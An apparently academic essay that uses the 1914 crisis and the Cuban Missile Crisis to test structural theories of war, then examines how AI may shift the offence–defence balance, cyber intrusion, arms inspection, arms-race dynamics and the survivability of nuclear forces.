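The First World War is also not a fair test of theories that it helped to inspire. Van Evera and Jack Snyder developed their accounts of the cult of the offensive largely from the events of 1914, so we should expect those accounts to fit. Lebow calls the war a "foundational or critical case" for theories based on the balance of power, deterrence, shifts in power between states and rational choice, but he thinks recent historical work raises serious problems for all of them.

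Comparing 1914 with earlier crises helps because the alliances were nearly the same. But since 1912 Russia had become stronger and more determined, Germany had enlarged its army, Kokovtsov had lost office and Franz Ferdinand had died. With so many changes and only one war, nobody can work out how much each contributed.

A single war in five crises is weak evidence of how likely each crisis was to lead to war. Suppose that chance was 20 per cent under one theory and 5 per cent under another. The probability of four peaceful crises followed by a war would be about 8 per cent under the first theory and 4 per cent under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should now favour the first by two to one, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that Europe's leaders were living in a fairly safe system and were unlucky.

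## Does the Cuban Missile Crisis count against structural explanations?

American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war in October 1962 and then backed away. They may have been lucky, just as Europe's leaders may have been unlucky in 1914. Their retreat from war looks like evidence that leaders can choose peace under great pressure, but how strong that evidence is depends on why they backed away and how much of the crisis they controlled.

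On 16 October President Kennedy learned that a U-2, an American spy plane, had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He and a group of advisers, later known as the ExCom, debated in secret for most of a week. Most of them, including Kennedy, first favoured an air strike, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Soviet cargo ships stopped short of the blockade two days later. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first condition publicly and the second secretly. On 28 October Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on Moscow radio.

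### Three ways to explain a government's actions

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the crisis to compare three models for explaining what governments do, in a 1969 article and in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). All three focus on a single state or what happens inside it, so they leave out the international system that interested Waltz.

Model I treats a government as one rational person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves a goal. Two analysts, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, had reasoned this way about the missiles. The Soviet Union sent more missiles to Cuba than it needed to protect the island, including expensive longer-range ones, so they concluded that it wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons.

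In Model II a government is a loose collection of large organizations, each with its own routines. Leaders can choose which routine to start but can seldom invent a new one in a crisis. Allison applied this to 1914 and argued that the tsar could order only full mobilization or none. He also argued that the tsar did not realize full mobilization meant war. Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that Russia's leaders did realize this.

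In Model III, top officials have different jobs, interests and amounts of influence. They bargain, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

Allison illustrated the models with a chess game watched on a screen that shows only the moves. Most people would assume that one player was planning the moves, but several groups might each be moving their own pieces by habit, or several players might be arguing over every move.

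### Why did nobody hide the missiles?

Khrushchev wanted to keep the missiles secret until they were ready to fire, but Soviet crews built the launch sites in plain view of American planes.

Model I treats governments as rational, so a government that leaves its missiles visible must have a reason. It may want its enemy to see them, but that hardly fits with shipping them in secret. Or it may have decided that hiding them would take too long. The second explanation is more plausible, but it shows a weakness of the model, since a clever analyst can find a purpose for almost any blunder.

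Allison's Model II suggests that the crews built the sites as they always had. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticize Allison but call this explanation an interesting alternative to the theory that the Soviets had engineering reasons for the layout.

Later evidence from the Soviet side supports much of the organizational explanation. According to the Belfer Center's *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, General Viktor Yesin, who took part in the operation, blames its secrecy for the poor camouflage. Only a few General Staff officers planned it, and none of them was a missile specialist. Nobody adapted the usual concealment methods to Cuba, so the units arrived with camouflage nets made for Russian conifer forests.

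In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified more records, which the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok used for their article *Blundering on the Brink*. The article's opening describes how Igor Statsenko, the general in charge of the missile division, flew over Cuba by helicopter in July 1962. His team found that the palm trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. The officers told their superiors at once, but the news never reached Khrushchev.

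But Khrushchev had heard much the same from Anastas Mikoyan, one of his closest colleagues. According to HistoryNet, Mikoyan warned him before the operation that Cuba had nowhere to hide the launchers and that the Americans would easily find them, and Khrushchev told him to drop the subject. He might have ignored Statsenko's report too, had it reached him. Model II therefore explains the wrong nets and the report that went astray, but the decision to gamble on secrecy was Khrushchev's own.

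### What happened without the leaders' orders?

The most dangerous day was 27 October, and some of its worst moments came from people whom neither leader was directing.

That morning an American U-2 pilot, Charles Maultsby, got lost on a flight near the North Pole. Dobbs recounts in *One minute to midnight* that the Northern Lights confused him and he strayed hundreds of miles into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters left Alaska to protect him. According to Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, each American jet carried nuclear-tipped missiles, which was standard procedure. Maultsby got home, and when Kennedy heard the news, he remarked, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a bomber.

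A Soviet missile battery shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island gave the order without asking Moscow, after failing to reach their commander. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed that the United States should respond to such an attack by bombing the battery responsible. Kennedy put off the reprisal, and the Soviet defence minister told his officers that they had been too hasty.

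The third incident involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that each carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), which collects declassified documents, describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns aboard the submarines. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal B-59 to surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this procedure but did not know that the submarines had nuclear weapons.

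Accounts differ on what the captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave his version to Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. In it, Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still under water and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then calmed down, consulted two other officers and decided to surface. One of them was Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

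In the other version, the danger came after B-59 surfaced that night. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, the raised structure on top of the submarine, and met searchlights, cannon fire and planes 20 to 30 metres overhead. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

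Neither Ketov nor Orlov was on the conning tower. Arkhipov was, but he gave only one known public talk about that night, in 1997, now available in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said the captain *could* have ordered an emergency dive and an attack, and did not mention his own part in calming the captain. He also disliked the publicity about the torpedo, and the brigade's 1962 draft report to Moscow left the incident out, so his silence proves little. The evidence makes a serious scare likely, but doesn't support the popular story that Arkhipov cast the deciding vote against a launch.

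### Would replacing one person have lowered the risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk gives different answers for the captain and for the president.

Suppose a crisis on this scale produces ten incidents like these, each with a one-in-fifty chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. The chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A perfectly calm captain on one submarine would remove the risk from one incident and lower the total to about 17 per cent. Keeping half of these planes, ships and batteries apart, so that only five incidents occur, would lower it to about 10 per cent. On these invented numbers, the danger from incidents is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, even though one steady officer may have prevented a nuclear explosion on 27 October.

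Replacing the president could have mattered much more. A president who had stuck with the air strike that most of the ExCom first wanted would have killed Soviet soldiers in the first hour. Kennedy preferred the blockade partly because it left the next move to Khrushchev, who could keep his ships away without a fight. He also asked the Navy, at the British ambassador's suggestion, to stop ships closer to Cuba so that Soviet leaders would have more time to think.

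Kennedy had been reading about 1914 in Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, published earlier in 1962, in which military schedules drag statesmen into war. The Library of America reports that he referred to its lessons repeatedly. During the crisis he told his brother Robert that he would not follow a course that would let someone write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*.

The decision to slow the crisis down was hard to carry out. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the Navy's command room to ask how it would stop the first ship. The Navy's chief replied that the regulations covered everything and suggested that McNamara go back to his office. Allison inferred from ships' positions that the Navy had probably not moved its blockade line as the president asked, though he admitted his reconstruction was partly speculative.

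Kennedy also had time to think because of when the missiles were discovered. Officials decided on 4 October to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were quarrelling over who should fly it. Kennedy later said that if the photographs had come another week later, he would probably have chosen less prudently. He chose caution, but he could do so only because the agencies' delay still left him a few days to decide.

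### Did the fear of nuclear war do the work?

A structuralist can accept all this and still deny that Kennedy's character was decisive. Each country could destroy some of the other's cities, so any sensible leaders would have looked for a way out, as Waltz would have expected. The leaders of 1914 did not face such certain and rapid destruction, and they had more reason to fear moving second.

The record of Kennedy's meetings gives this reply some support. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*, he decided to do whatever he could to avoid an invasion and a war once the Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted that air strikes might miss some missiles. The general who would have commanded the strike promised no more than 90 per cent success. Cuba had 36 medium-range missiles, so that would have left three or four, each of which could have destroyed an American city.

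The United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union, but a structural explanation does not require equal arsenals, because a handful of surviving Soviet missiles was enough to worry Kennedy. McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in the 1980s that American *conventional* superiority in the Caribbean had resolved the crisis by making restraint and the blockade possible. This explanation also rests on the distribution of power, though not on mutual vulnerability.

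The Joint Chiefs are a bigger problem for the structuralist. They knew about the same missiles and risk of retaliation as Kennedy, yet they kept recommending an attack. Mutual vulnerability did not make every informed person cautious. A structuralist can answer that recommending a war is easier than ordering one, and that a general in Kennedy's position might have hesitated too. Truman and Eisenhower had held back from a first strike when the decision was theirs.

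The vulnerability Kennedy saw also depended on what organizations told him. The Air Force had planned a massive attack of at least 500 sorties, partly because its manuals classed the Soviet missiles as mobile. In fact, a crew needed six days to take one apart and set it up elsewhere. When officials noticed this in the second week, they restored a smaller strike as an option. Better staff work a week earlier might have made the air strike more attractive to Kennedy.

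American intelligence also erred in the other direction. Analysts had concluded that nuclear warheads had probably never arrived in Cuba, but History News Network's *New book lays out for the first time the full story* puts the number there at 162, so an invasion force would have faced a danger that its planners underestimated. In both cases the leaders could respond only to the situation as their officials described it, much as leaders in 1914, in Van Evera's account, responded to a largely imaginary first-mover advantage.

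Mutual vulnerability also explains the behaviour of people who consider the consequences, but it does much less to explain that of Savitsky, who, if Orlov is right, expected to die and wanted to take the Americans with him.

Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The peaceful ending does little to prove him wrong, since peace was twice as likely as war if the true chance of war was one in three. Peace would be only about one and a half times as likely under a theory that put the chance of war at one in fifty as under Kennedy's lower figure. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023) finds that recent histories tend to describe the crisis as both lucky and nearly catastrophic.

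### Were the routines as powerful as Allison thought?

Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)* (1972), objected that presidents matter far more than Allison's second and third models allow. In a passage that Bendor and Hammond quote, Krasner writes that the president "chooses most of the important players and sets the rules". He can also take personal charge of whatever he thinks important. Krasner worried that blaming bureaucracies lets leaders escape responsibility for decisions that voters are supposed to judge.

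Bendor and Hammond raise a different objection, that Allison made the rational actor model too easy to reject. The government in his version, Model I, tends to have one goal, although Khrushchev could have wanted both to improve the nuclear balance and to protect Cuba. It also pays too little attention to how its opponent will respond. They illustrate the second point with a game in which the United States chooses how closely to watch Cuba and the Soviet Union chooses whether to send missiles.

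| American payoff | Soviet Union sends missiles | Soviet Union does not |
|---|---|---|
| Close inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

If the Soviet Union is sure to send missiles, the United States should inspect closely. But if the United States is sure to inspect closely, the Soviet Union should not send any, and the close inspection is wasted. The only stable solution is for both to be unpredictable. With these payoffs, the United States is indifferent between the two kinds of inspection when the chance of missiles is 60 per cent, since each is worth 0.2. A government can therefore be surprised without any failure in its agencies. This weakens Allison's case for looking inside the state, because some of what he explained by routines might also follow from two rational governments trying to outguess each other.

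Bendor and Hammond point out that routines built from simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. Chess has only six kinds of piece, yet nobody can exhaust its possible games. They also ask how the United States could have found the missiles or run a blockade without established routines. As for Model III, they see little sign of bargaining in the ExCom, where Kennedy made the decisions. Its members may have disagreed because they made different predictions about what the Soviets would do, not because they were defending their departments.

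David Welch reviewed the evidence for Models II and III in *International Security* in 1992. He found that routines constrained leaders less than Allison had claimed, and that officials' jobs were a poor guide to their opinions. Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book in 1999, but Bernstein thinks it left some of the conceptual problems unsolved, as he writes in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

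These criticisms are convincing about the decisions Kennedy made himself, such as choosing the blockade, but less so about the events of 27 October. Krasner argues that a president can intervene in whatever he thinks important, but Kennedy could not intervene in Maultsby's flight until he knew the plane was off course, and he never knew about the torpedo on B-59.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined this kind of danger in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories about organizations that handle dangerous technology. One holds that good training, strong leadership and backup systems can make them extremely reliable. The other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in complicated systems where one failure quickly leads to another. Sagan expected the record of American nuclear forces to favour the first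 theory, since no accidental war had occurred, but he found so many close calls that he thought the second explained more.

One false alarm during the crisis happened on the night of 25 October 1962. A guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which was the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed that war had started, but an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

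Sagan's work complicates Bendor and Hammond's argument that backups can make an organization more reliable than its parts. If three independent teams each have a 70 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. But the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of three alarm systems has a 2 per cent chance of going off by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 6 per cent. At Volk Field, the dangerous signal came from a system meant to protect the base.

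Sagan could not show how close any of these incidents came to causing a war, because something or someone stopped each one. But his evidence concerns what large forces on alert do while the president is choosing. His argument therefore doesn't require routines to dictate the president's choices, and Krasner's objection hardly affects it.

### A useful mistake about 1914

Kennedy drew on more than one historical lesson. In his speech of 22 October he said that the 1930s had taught the danger of leaving aggression unchecked, and this was one of his reasons for confronting Khrushchev. Tuchman's book influenced how he did so. The book cannot have been his only reason for caution, because he had distrusted confident military advice since the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The remark about *The Missiles of October* also comes from his brother, who wanted posterity to admire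 the president's handling of the crisis.

Still, Tuchman's book probably helped, even though most historians now reject its account of how the war began. The National Interest calls her interpretation mistaken but of considerable value during the crisis. Her warning about armed forces that move without their leaders fitted 1962 better than 1914, because Kennedy's pilots and ships were doing things he had not ordered and did not know about. If he had read a more accurate history, in which ministers understood the risks and took them anyway, he might have worried less about losing control.

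## Does AI favour attackers, and can rivals tell attack from defence?

In September 1962 the Soviet government declared that the weapons it was sending to Cuba were defensive. Khrushchev may well have wanted to deter an American invasion, but missiles that could deter one could also destroy Washington. The case involves both of Jervis's variables, the offence–defence balance and distinguishability. AI is harder to judge than a missile on both, because it has many military uses and the answers may differ between them.

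### When both sides search harder

Analysts usually ask whether a new weapon helps attackers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides get more of what they already have. They showed that the balance between attack and defence often shifts even when both sides grow equally, as when two neighbouring armies both double in size.

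Suppose a defender has too few soldiers to cover its border. If both armies grow a little, the attacker can send more troops through the gaps. If they keep growing, the defender can eventually hold the whole border. Soldiers under cover can usually stop an equal number of attackers, so most attacks would then fail. In 1940 German armies went round the Maginot Line, a chain of French fortifications. Partly because of its cost, the line stopped short of the Belgian frontier. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

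They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. Attackers prize a "zero day", a flaw that the software's makers and users do not yet know about. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws and both sides search at random, with attackers finding *A* flaws and defenders finding *D*. Defenders repair the flaws they find, so on average attackers are left with *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws they can use. The second column of the table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

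| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws that only the attackers know | Flaws usable against an organization that installs half the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so the defenders' work does little to stop the attackers. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla had used this point to question whether looking for flaws makes software safer. When both sides find most of the flaws, the defenders have already repaired nearly everything the attackers discover. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

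The third column takes into account that a repair protects only those who install it, which the model leaves out. An organization that installs a random half of the repairs becomes steadily easier to attack as both sides improve, and never gains the defenders' advantage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* examines the balance between attack and defence for such organizations, which its 2025 subtitle calls "trailing-edge organizations".

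Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If both used similar AI tools, they might find many of the same flaws, which would help the defenders. In the extreme case, both would find the same ten, leaving the attackers with none. New flaws would help the attackers. Rohlf (2024), in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers but accepts that it might create more openings than it closes. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect was ambiguous and that defenders would win in the long run only if their tools found flaws faster than programmers introduced them.

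In some contests, defenders may never be able to counter every attack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of biology, where even a very good AI system for predicting protein shapes may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

By late 2026 AI had made breaking into computers much easier. Earlier that year Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 1 December AISI announced that two models had beaten its hardest test network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that nobody had planted a flaw in that network for the models to find.

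That result measures attack alone. No defenders were watching the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. To test the balance between attack and defence, the testers would also have to give the same models to a team defending the network. The security company Irregular found similar progress against real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for an earlier one, though neither solved any in the hardest class.

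Defenders were also finding more flaws. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

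Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But it also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

These attacks fit the third column of the table better than the second. AI was helping attackers against organizations that had not applied available fixes, but it was much less clear that it helped them against careful ones. However, the NCSC's evidence has a gap, because it is less likely to learn of intruders who skilfully exploit unknown flaws.

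Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so a thousand repairs in a month cannot show how close defenders are to finding them all. If the number of monthly repairs fell while everyone searched harder, that would suggest the flaws were running out.

### Cheap drones over Ukraine

On land, the most discussed evidence comes from the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Both armies came to rely on small, cheap drones, some to watch the enemy and others to carry explosives.

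These drones arguably help the defender. An army that gathers tanks and trucks for an assault can no longer hide them, and a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a vehicle worth millions. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, the defender cannot foresee where the attacker will strike. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, for example, Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops among many possible landing places. Constant surveillance from the air makes such surprise much harder, and the front in Ukraine moved slowly for long periods.

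The opposing argument is that attackers use the same drones to destroy supply trucks and pin defenders in their positions, so that small groups of infantry can advance. The front's slow movement is weak evidence against this view, because minefields, artillery and shortages of trained soldiers also held attackers back.

Drones also strike cities, power stations and refineries far behind the front, where a different calculation applies. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a model of missile defence in which the defender spreads its interceptors evenly across the incoming missiles. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, on average two missiles out of ten get through, or twenty out of a hundred, so the damage grows with the size of the attack even if the defender adds interceptors at the same rate. They doubt that a defender could ever launch enough interceptors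 to stop everything, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "far from certain".

Cheap drones may therefore make it harder to conquer a country and easier to damage one. This matters for the security dilemma because a state that fears for its survival has more reason to arm or strike early than one that expects to lose some refineries. The difficulty of conquest is less reassuring to people facing attackers who do not want territory. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022.

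AI can let one operator control more drones, and it can steer a drone to its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Both armies can use it in these ways, so it may strengthen whichever already has the advantage, attack or defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), think that increases in quantity are easier to forecast than new kinds of weapon, whose best uses soldiers discover only by trial and error.

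Even a correct forecast of whether AI will favour attackers would not settle how worried to be. In the model by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because each state must arm heavily to deter the others and any war is large. AI could therefore leave states worse off even if it helped attackers only a little.

### Breaking in to see what is coming

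A government that wants to keep foreign hackers out of its networks can learn a lot by entering the hackers' own networks. Buchanan (2017) argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two countries that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will therefore often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, drew an example from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The NSA was trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers. Its own hackers traced the group's route across the internet and broke into five of the computers it worked from. Buchanan writes in an extract from his book that they found the code of the group's new tools and its future targets, which included biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use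 this information to block attacks before they arrived.

If the Chinese hackers had found the Americans in their machines, they could not have known that the purpose was defensive. Lawfare's review of the book sets out the argument in three steps:

1. A state that may want to attack a network later has to break in well in advance, because a serious attack takes long preparation.
2. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in.
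3. A state that discovers an intruder therefore has reason to expect the worst, and to break into more foreign networks itself.

A country that stationed troops on its neighbour's soil to get early warning of an invasion would itself be accused of invading. Governments tolerate spying much more readily. But a spy inside a power company's network may need only a few more commands to turn off the power, so the target has to guess what the intruder will do next. If officials also believe that attack is easier than defence, cyberspace fits Jervis's doubly dangerous world.

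Three scholars questioned parts of this argument in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a review forum. Rebecca Slayton denied that cyberspace as a whole favours attackers. She argued that breaking into an office network on the internet is much easier than breaking into an isolated network in a hostile country, and that a well-run organization can make defence cheaper. She added that military officials who stress the power of attack are often asking for more money and authority for their own hackers, much as generals before 1914 had their own reasons to prefer the offensive.

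Slayton also cited the political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument that easy hacking might make conventional war less attractive. An advancing army usually depends on its communications more than a dug-in one does, so hackers who disrupt communications would hurt the invader more.

Jon Lindsay accepted that states constantly break into each other's networks but doubted that this leads to war. A state that uses its hidden access to cause damage reveals how it got in and loses a source of intelligence, so it usually prefers to keep watching. Lindsay pointed out that neither Maultsby's stray U-2 in 1962 nor cyber intrusions had started a war.

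Buchanan agreed that no government had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but was less confident that this would last. In 1998 American officials feared that intrusions into military computers were the prelude to an attack by Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, but the intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. Buchanan also replied to Slayton that the true balance between attack and defence matters less than what officials believe it to be, because they act on their beliefs.

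The record supports Lindsay's view for ordinary times. Buchanan mainly fears that a government already in a crisis will discover an intruder, and the record offers little evidence about that because it mostly covers calmer periods. AI may make such discoveries more common. If a group of hackers can use AI to try a hundred networks in the time one used to take, governments will find more intruders and have less time to work out who sent each one.

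Better defence can also alarm rivals. Rohlf observes that small states use hacking to spy on much richer countries. If AI closed most of the holes in American networks, those states would lose their cheap access and might fear what the United States would do once it was safe from retaliation in kind. Jervis had noted the same problem with anti-missile defences.

### What could an inspector learn from an AI system?

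Looking at an AI model does not show whether it is for attack or defence. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes advanced AI as largely neutral between the two. Methods that learn to recognize unusual activity on a network can detect intruders, but they can also help intruders avoid detection. A model that finds software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an air force to exploit.

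Computing power is also a poor guide to intentions. A satellite photograph of a large data centre and its power supply can help rivals estimate how much AI work a country can do, but the same chips can train a system to read medical scans or to plan air raids.

Inspectors on the ground could learn more. They could count the chips and, if the operators kept honest records, check how much computing went into each model. They could also test whether a finished model can break into networks. These checks would measure a model's abilities, which are a poor guide to its owner's intentions, because a model good enough to defend a power grid will probably be good at attacking one.

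The best evidence of whether a model is meant for attack or defence would come from how it is deployed. An inspector might check whether it is connected to weapons or whether an officer must approve each strike. A system with no link to a launcher looks more defensive than offensive. But engineers can change these connections quickly and copy a model much faster than a country can build a warship, so an inspector's findings may be out of date within months.

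Inspection also raises Buchanan's dilemma. An inspector with enough access to examine a model thoroughly might be able to steal it or learn how to attack the network it runs on, so each government would have to judge whether the inspectors had come to check its models or to spy.

A government can instead try to show its intentions by giving something up. Buchanan recommends that states disclose zero days so that companies can repair them, since a state that planned to use a flaw would want to keep it secret. The value of this signal depends on how often rivals find the same flaws. If AI tools led everyone to the same ones, a secret stockpile would soon be worthless, and disclosing it would be weak evidence of peaceful intentions. If rivals rarely found the same flaws, disclosure would be a real sacrifice, and governments would be less willing to make it. Outsiders also couldn't check that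 a government had disclosed everything it knew.

Blagden describes a wider dispute about such signals. Defensive realists think that a state can reveal peaceful intentions through the forces it chooses, while offensive realists reply that an aggressor has every reason to imitate a peaceful state. When imitation meant building fortresses instead of tanks, an aggressor gave up some of its ability to attack. It gives up much less if peaceful and aggressive states would buy the same chips and train the same models, so AI strengthens the offensive realists' case.

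### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that competition in military AI is better described as a security dilemma. He considered it a mistake to call it an arms race, as politicians and journalists often do. AI, he wrote, is less like a missile than like electricity, which armies use along with everyone else.

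Scharre tested the phrase "AI arms race" against a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, two rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because each is responding to the other. Spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year after inflation, and perhaps by as much as 25, compared with a normal rate of about 4 or 5. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at 5 billion dollars in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than 700 billion and a far smaller share than navies took during the Anglo-German naval race before 1914.

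The competition can still leave everyone worse off. Scharre's example is poison gas. Germany's interest in it before and during the First World War came partly from fear of French research, and the gas made soldiers on both sides suffer without giving either side much advantage.

Scharre's main worry about AI is speed. Machines react faster than people, so an army that leaves decisions to them may force its rival to do the same. Bob Work saw that this pressure could arise even if the rival's machines made bad decisions. Automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes, and regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but there is no authority above states that can halt a battle in the same way.

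Scharre also fears that militaries will rush systems into service. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, shows that this can happen even without a close race. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people.

One weakness of Scharre's argument is that Wallace's measure could miss an intense competition in software. The measure suits battleships, which took up a large share of a navy's money. But if the Pentagon had raised its AI spending fivefold in a single year, its total budget would have grown by less than 3 per cent. Scharre also wrote before most of the recent progress in AI, and in 2026 Kempkey and colleagues described arms race dynamics as already visible. Scharre accepts that "arms race" fits in the biologist's sense, in which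 predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains an advantage.

*AI and Arms Races*, by the Washington think tank CEPA, raises a problem with calling AI competition an "arms race" or a "security dilemma". Most AI development comes from companies pursuing profit and market share. If they would build much the same systems without a foreign rival, fear between states explains less of the competition than either term implies, and reassuring the other government would do less to slow it. Fear could still explain how quickly armies adopt what the companies build.

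In an essay that CNAS (2019) summarizes, Scharre warned that believing in an AI race could make every country rush to use unsafe systems. He therefore wants governments to stop talking about races, invest visibly in testing and be open about how they test. Each government also benefits if its rival tests well, because a rival's faulty system could start a war by accident. But careful testing makes weapons more reliable as well as safer, so a government that shares its methods may give its rival better weapons while reducing the risk of accidents.

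## Could AI make striking first look attractive?

A rival's AI system could also make war more likely by working well. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to strike, hiding a country's missiles raised its threshold for attacking from one-third to 0.8. An enemy whose software could find the missiles would push that threshold back down.

### Could AI find the submarines?

On land, drones can watch for missile-carrying trucks, and software can combine the drones' images with other intelligence fast enough to follow a truck as it moves. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Russian submarines cross to reach the open Atlantic. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, an American naval research programme called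 Task Force Ocean set out to train software to track objects at sea better than people can.

The main physical reason to doubt that AI could find missile submarines is that seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance. Hunters therefore depend mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines make very little of it. Software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached a sensor. It also needs training examples, and a navy has few recordings of an enemy's newest boats.

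Missile trucks on land are hard to hit because they can move before an attacking missile arrives. Suppose a drone spots a truck and the attacker launches a missile that takes 30 minutes to reach it. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep watching the truck and redirect the missile in flight, while the defender shot down drones and sent out decoys.

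The attacker also has to find nearly everything at once. If a country has five missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all five is only about 59 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure, it would need a 99 per cent chance against each one. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry twenty missiles, most of them with several warheads. Countries with small forces are more vulnerable. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to find only that one.

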